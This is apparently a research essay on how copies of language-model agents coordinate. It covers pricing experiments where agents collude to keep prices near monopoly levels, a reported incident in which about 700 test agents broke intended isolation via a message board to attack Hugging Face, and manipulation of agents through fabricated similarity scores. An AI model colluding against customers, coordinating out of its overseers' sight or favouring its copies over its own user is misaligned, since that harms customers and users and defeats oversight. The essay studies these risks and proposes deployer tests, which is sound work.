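In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four language models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. Lee scored their profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the most the firms could earn by acting as a monopoly. Four instances of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 72%, and four of a DeepSeek model reached 24%. Four instances of GPT-5 nano made no profit above the competitive level, because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers.

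Reciprocity explains this better than similarity does. The prompt didn't say which models the rivals used, but each firm could see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds and respond to a price cut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to test more directly how concern for future profit affects prices. Two sellers told to maximise long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. Two short-sighted sellers priced at about the competitive level, and a mixed pair priced 10% above it.

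Adding competitors may protect customers, but not reliably. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three long-sighted sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's groups of four Claude or Gemini instances kept most of the monopoly profit.

Using different models isn't a reliable remedy either. Lee found no significant difference overall between markets with one model and markets with several, but mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller model together still set prices 21% above the competitive level.

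Sellers that reason evidentially might also keep prices high if they learned that their rivals ran the same model, even in a single round, when nobody could punish a price cut. A marketplace that tells agents how similar they are could therefore help them cooperate against its customers.

Correlated behaviour can also hurt outsiders when nobody intends to cooperate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for a single asset. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. But when every model read the same false commentary saying the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value, the models made the price less accurate. With only models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. In a real market, people who had never used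 the model could lose money.

These examples differ from cases where large groups of agents coordinate by sending messages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated on a message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The incident shows that many instances can coordinate when they have a way to communicate, but it isn't evidence that they would do so merely because they reason alike.

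### False claims of similarity

An agent that cooperates with similar players gives others a reason to pretend to be similar. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents, and some models cooperate even when a score comes from coin tosses.

The danger grows with the number of copies, since a false claim that works on one instance will probably work on many others. Even proof that another agent runs the same model doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate, because its owner may have told it to talk about similarity and then defect.

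An evidential reasoner can allow for doubtful claims by lowering its estimate of b. Suppose another agent claims to be 80% similar, and will defect regardless if the claim is false. If the claim is true with probability t, the reasoner should use a similarity of 0.8t. On the standard matrix, cooperating is then worthwhile only if t is above 62.5%. A claim from an unknown agent with an obvious reason to lie should rarely meet that threshold, but a score from a platform that has tested both agents might.

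### What a deployer can measure

A deployer can measure baseline agreement by running many instances on the decisions they will make in use, such as which applicants to reject, without rewarding them for matching. Some pairs should receive the same prompt, while in other pairs each instance should receive a different user's instructions and documents. The difference in agreement shows how much the users' prompts make the instances diverge. Where there are right answers, the deployer should also measure how often instances make the same errors, and use Begin and colleagues' formula to estimate how many independent opinions the group provides. These figures help predict shared mistakes but, as explained earlier, they aren't estimates of b.

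To test how instances respond to stated similarity, the deployer can turn a typical decision into a one-off dilemma and vary the similarity score from 0% to 100%. The deployer should also vary whether the score comes from the platform, the other agent, or a process that the prompt says is random. An instance that cooperates just as much in all these cases is easy to exploit. The deployer should vary the number of other agents too, since a model that responds sensibly to one copy may not do so with ten.

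**Behaviour when goals differ.** To test whether instances favour their copies, a deployer can have two instances work first for the same user and then for users with competing interests, keeping the prompts otherwise as similar as possible. The deployer should compare how an instance treats a copy, a different model whose choices are equally correlated with its own, and a different model whose choices are unrelated to its own. An instance that gives a copy better terms than the equally correlated model, at its own user's expense, is favouring the copy because it is a copy.

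The results should include effects on people outside the game. In a pricing test, for example, the deployer can compare prices with the competitive level, both in a single round and when more rounds may follow. If prices are high only when more rounds may follow, reciprocity is the likely cause, and hiding rivals' past prices may help. If prices are high even in a single round, but only when sellers know their rivals are copies, evidential reasoning is more likely, and the marketplace should stop disclosing which model each seller uses.
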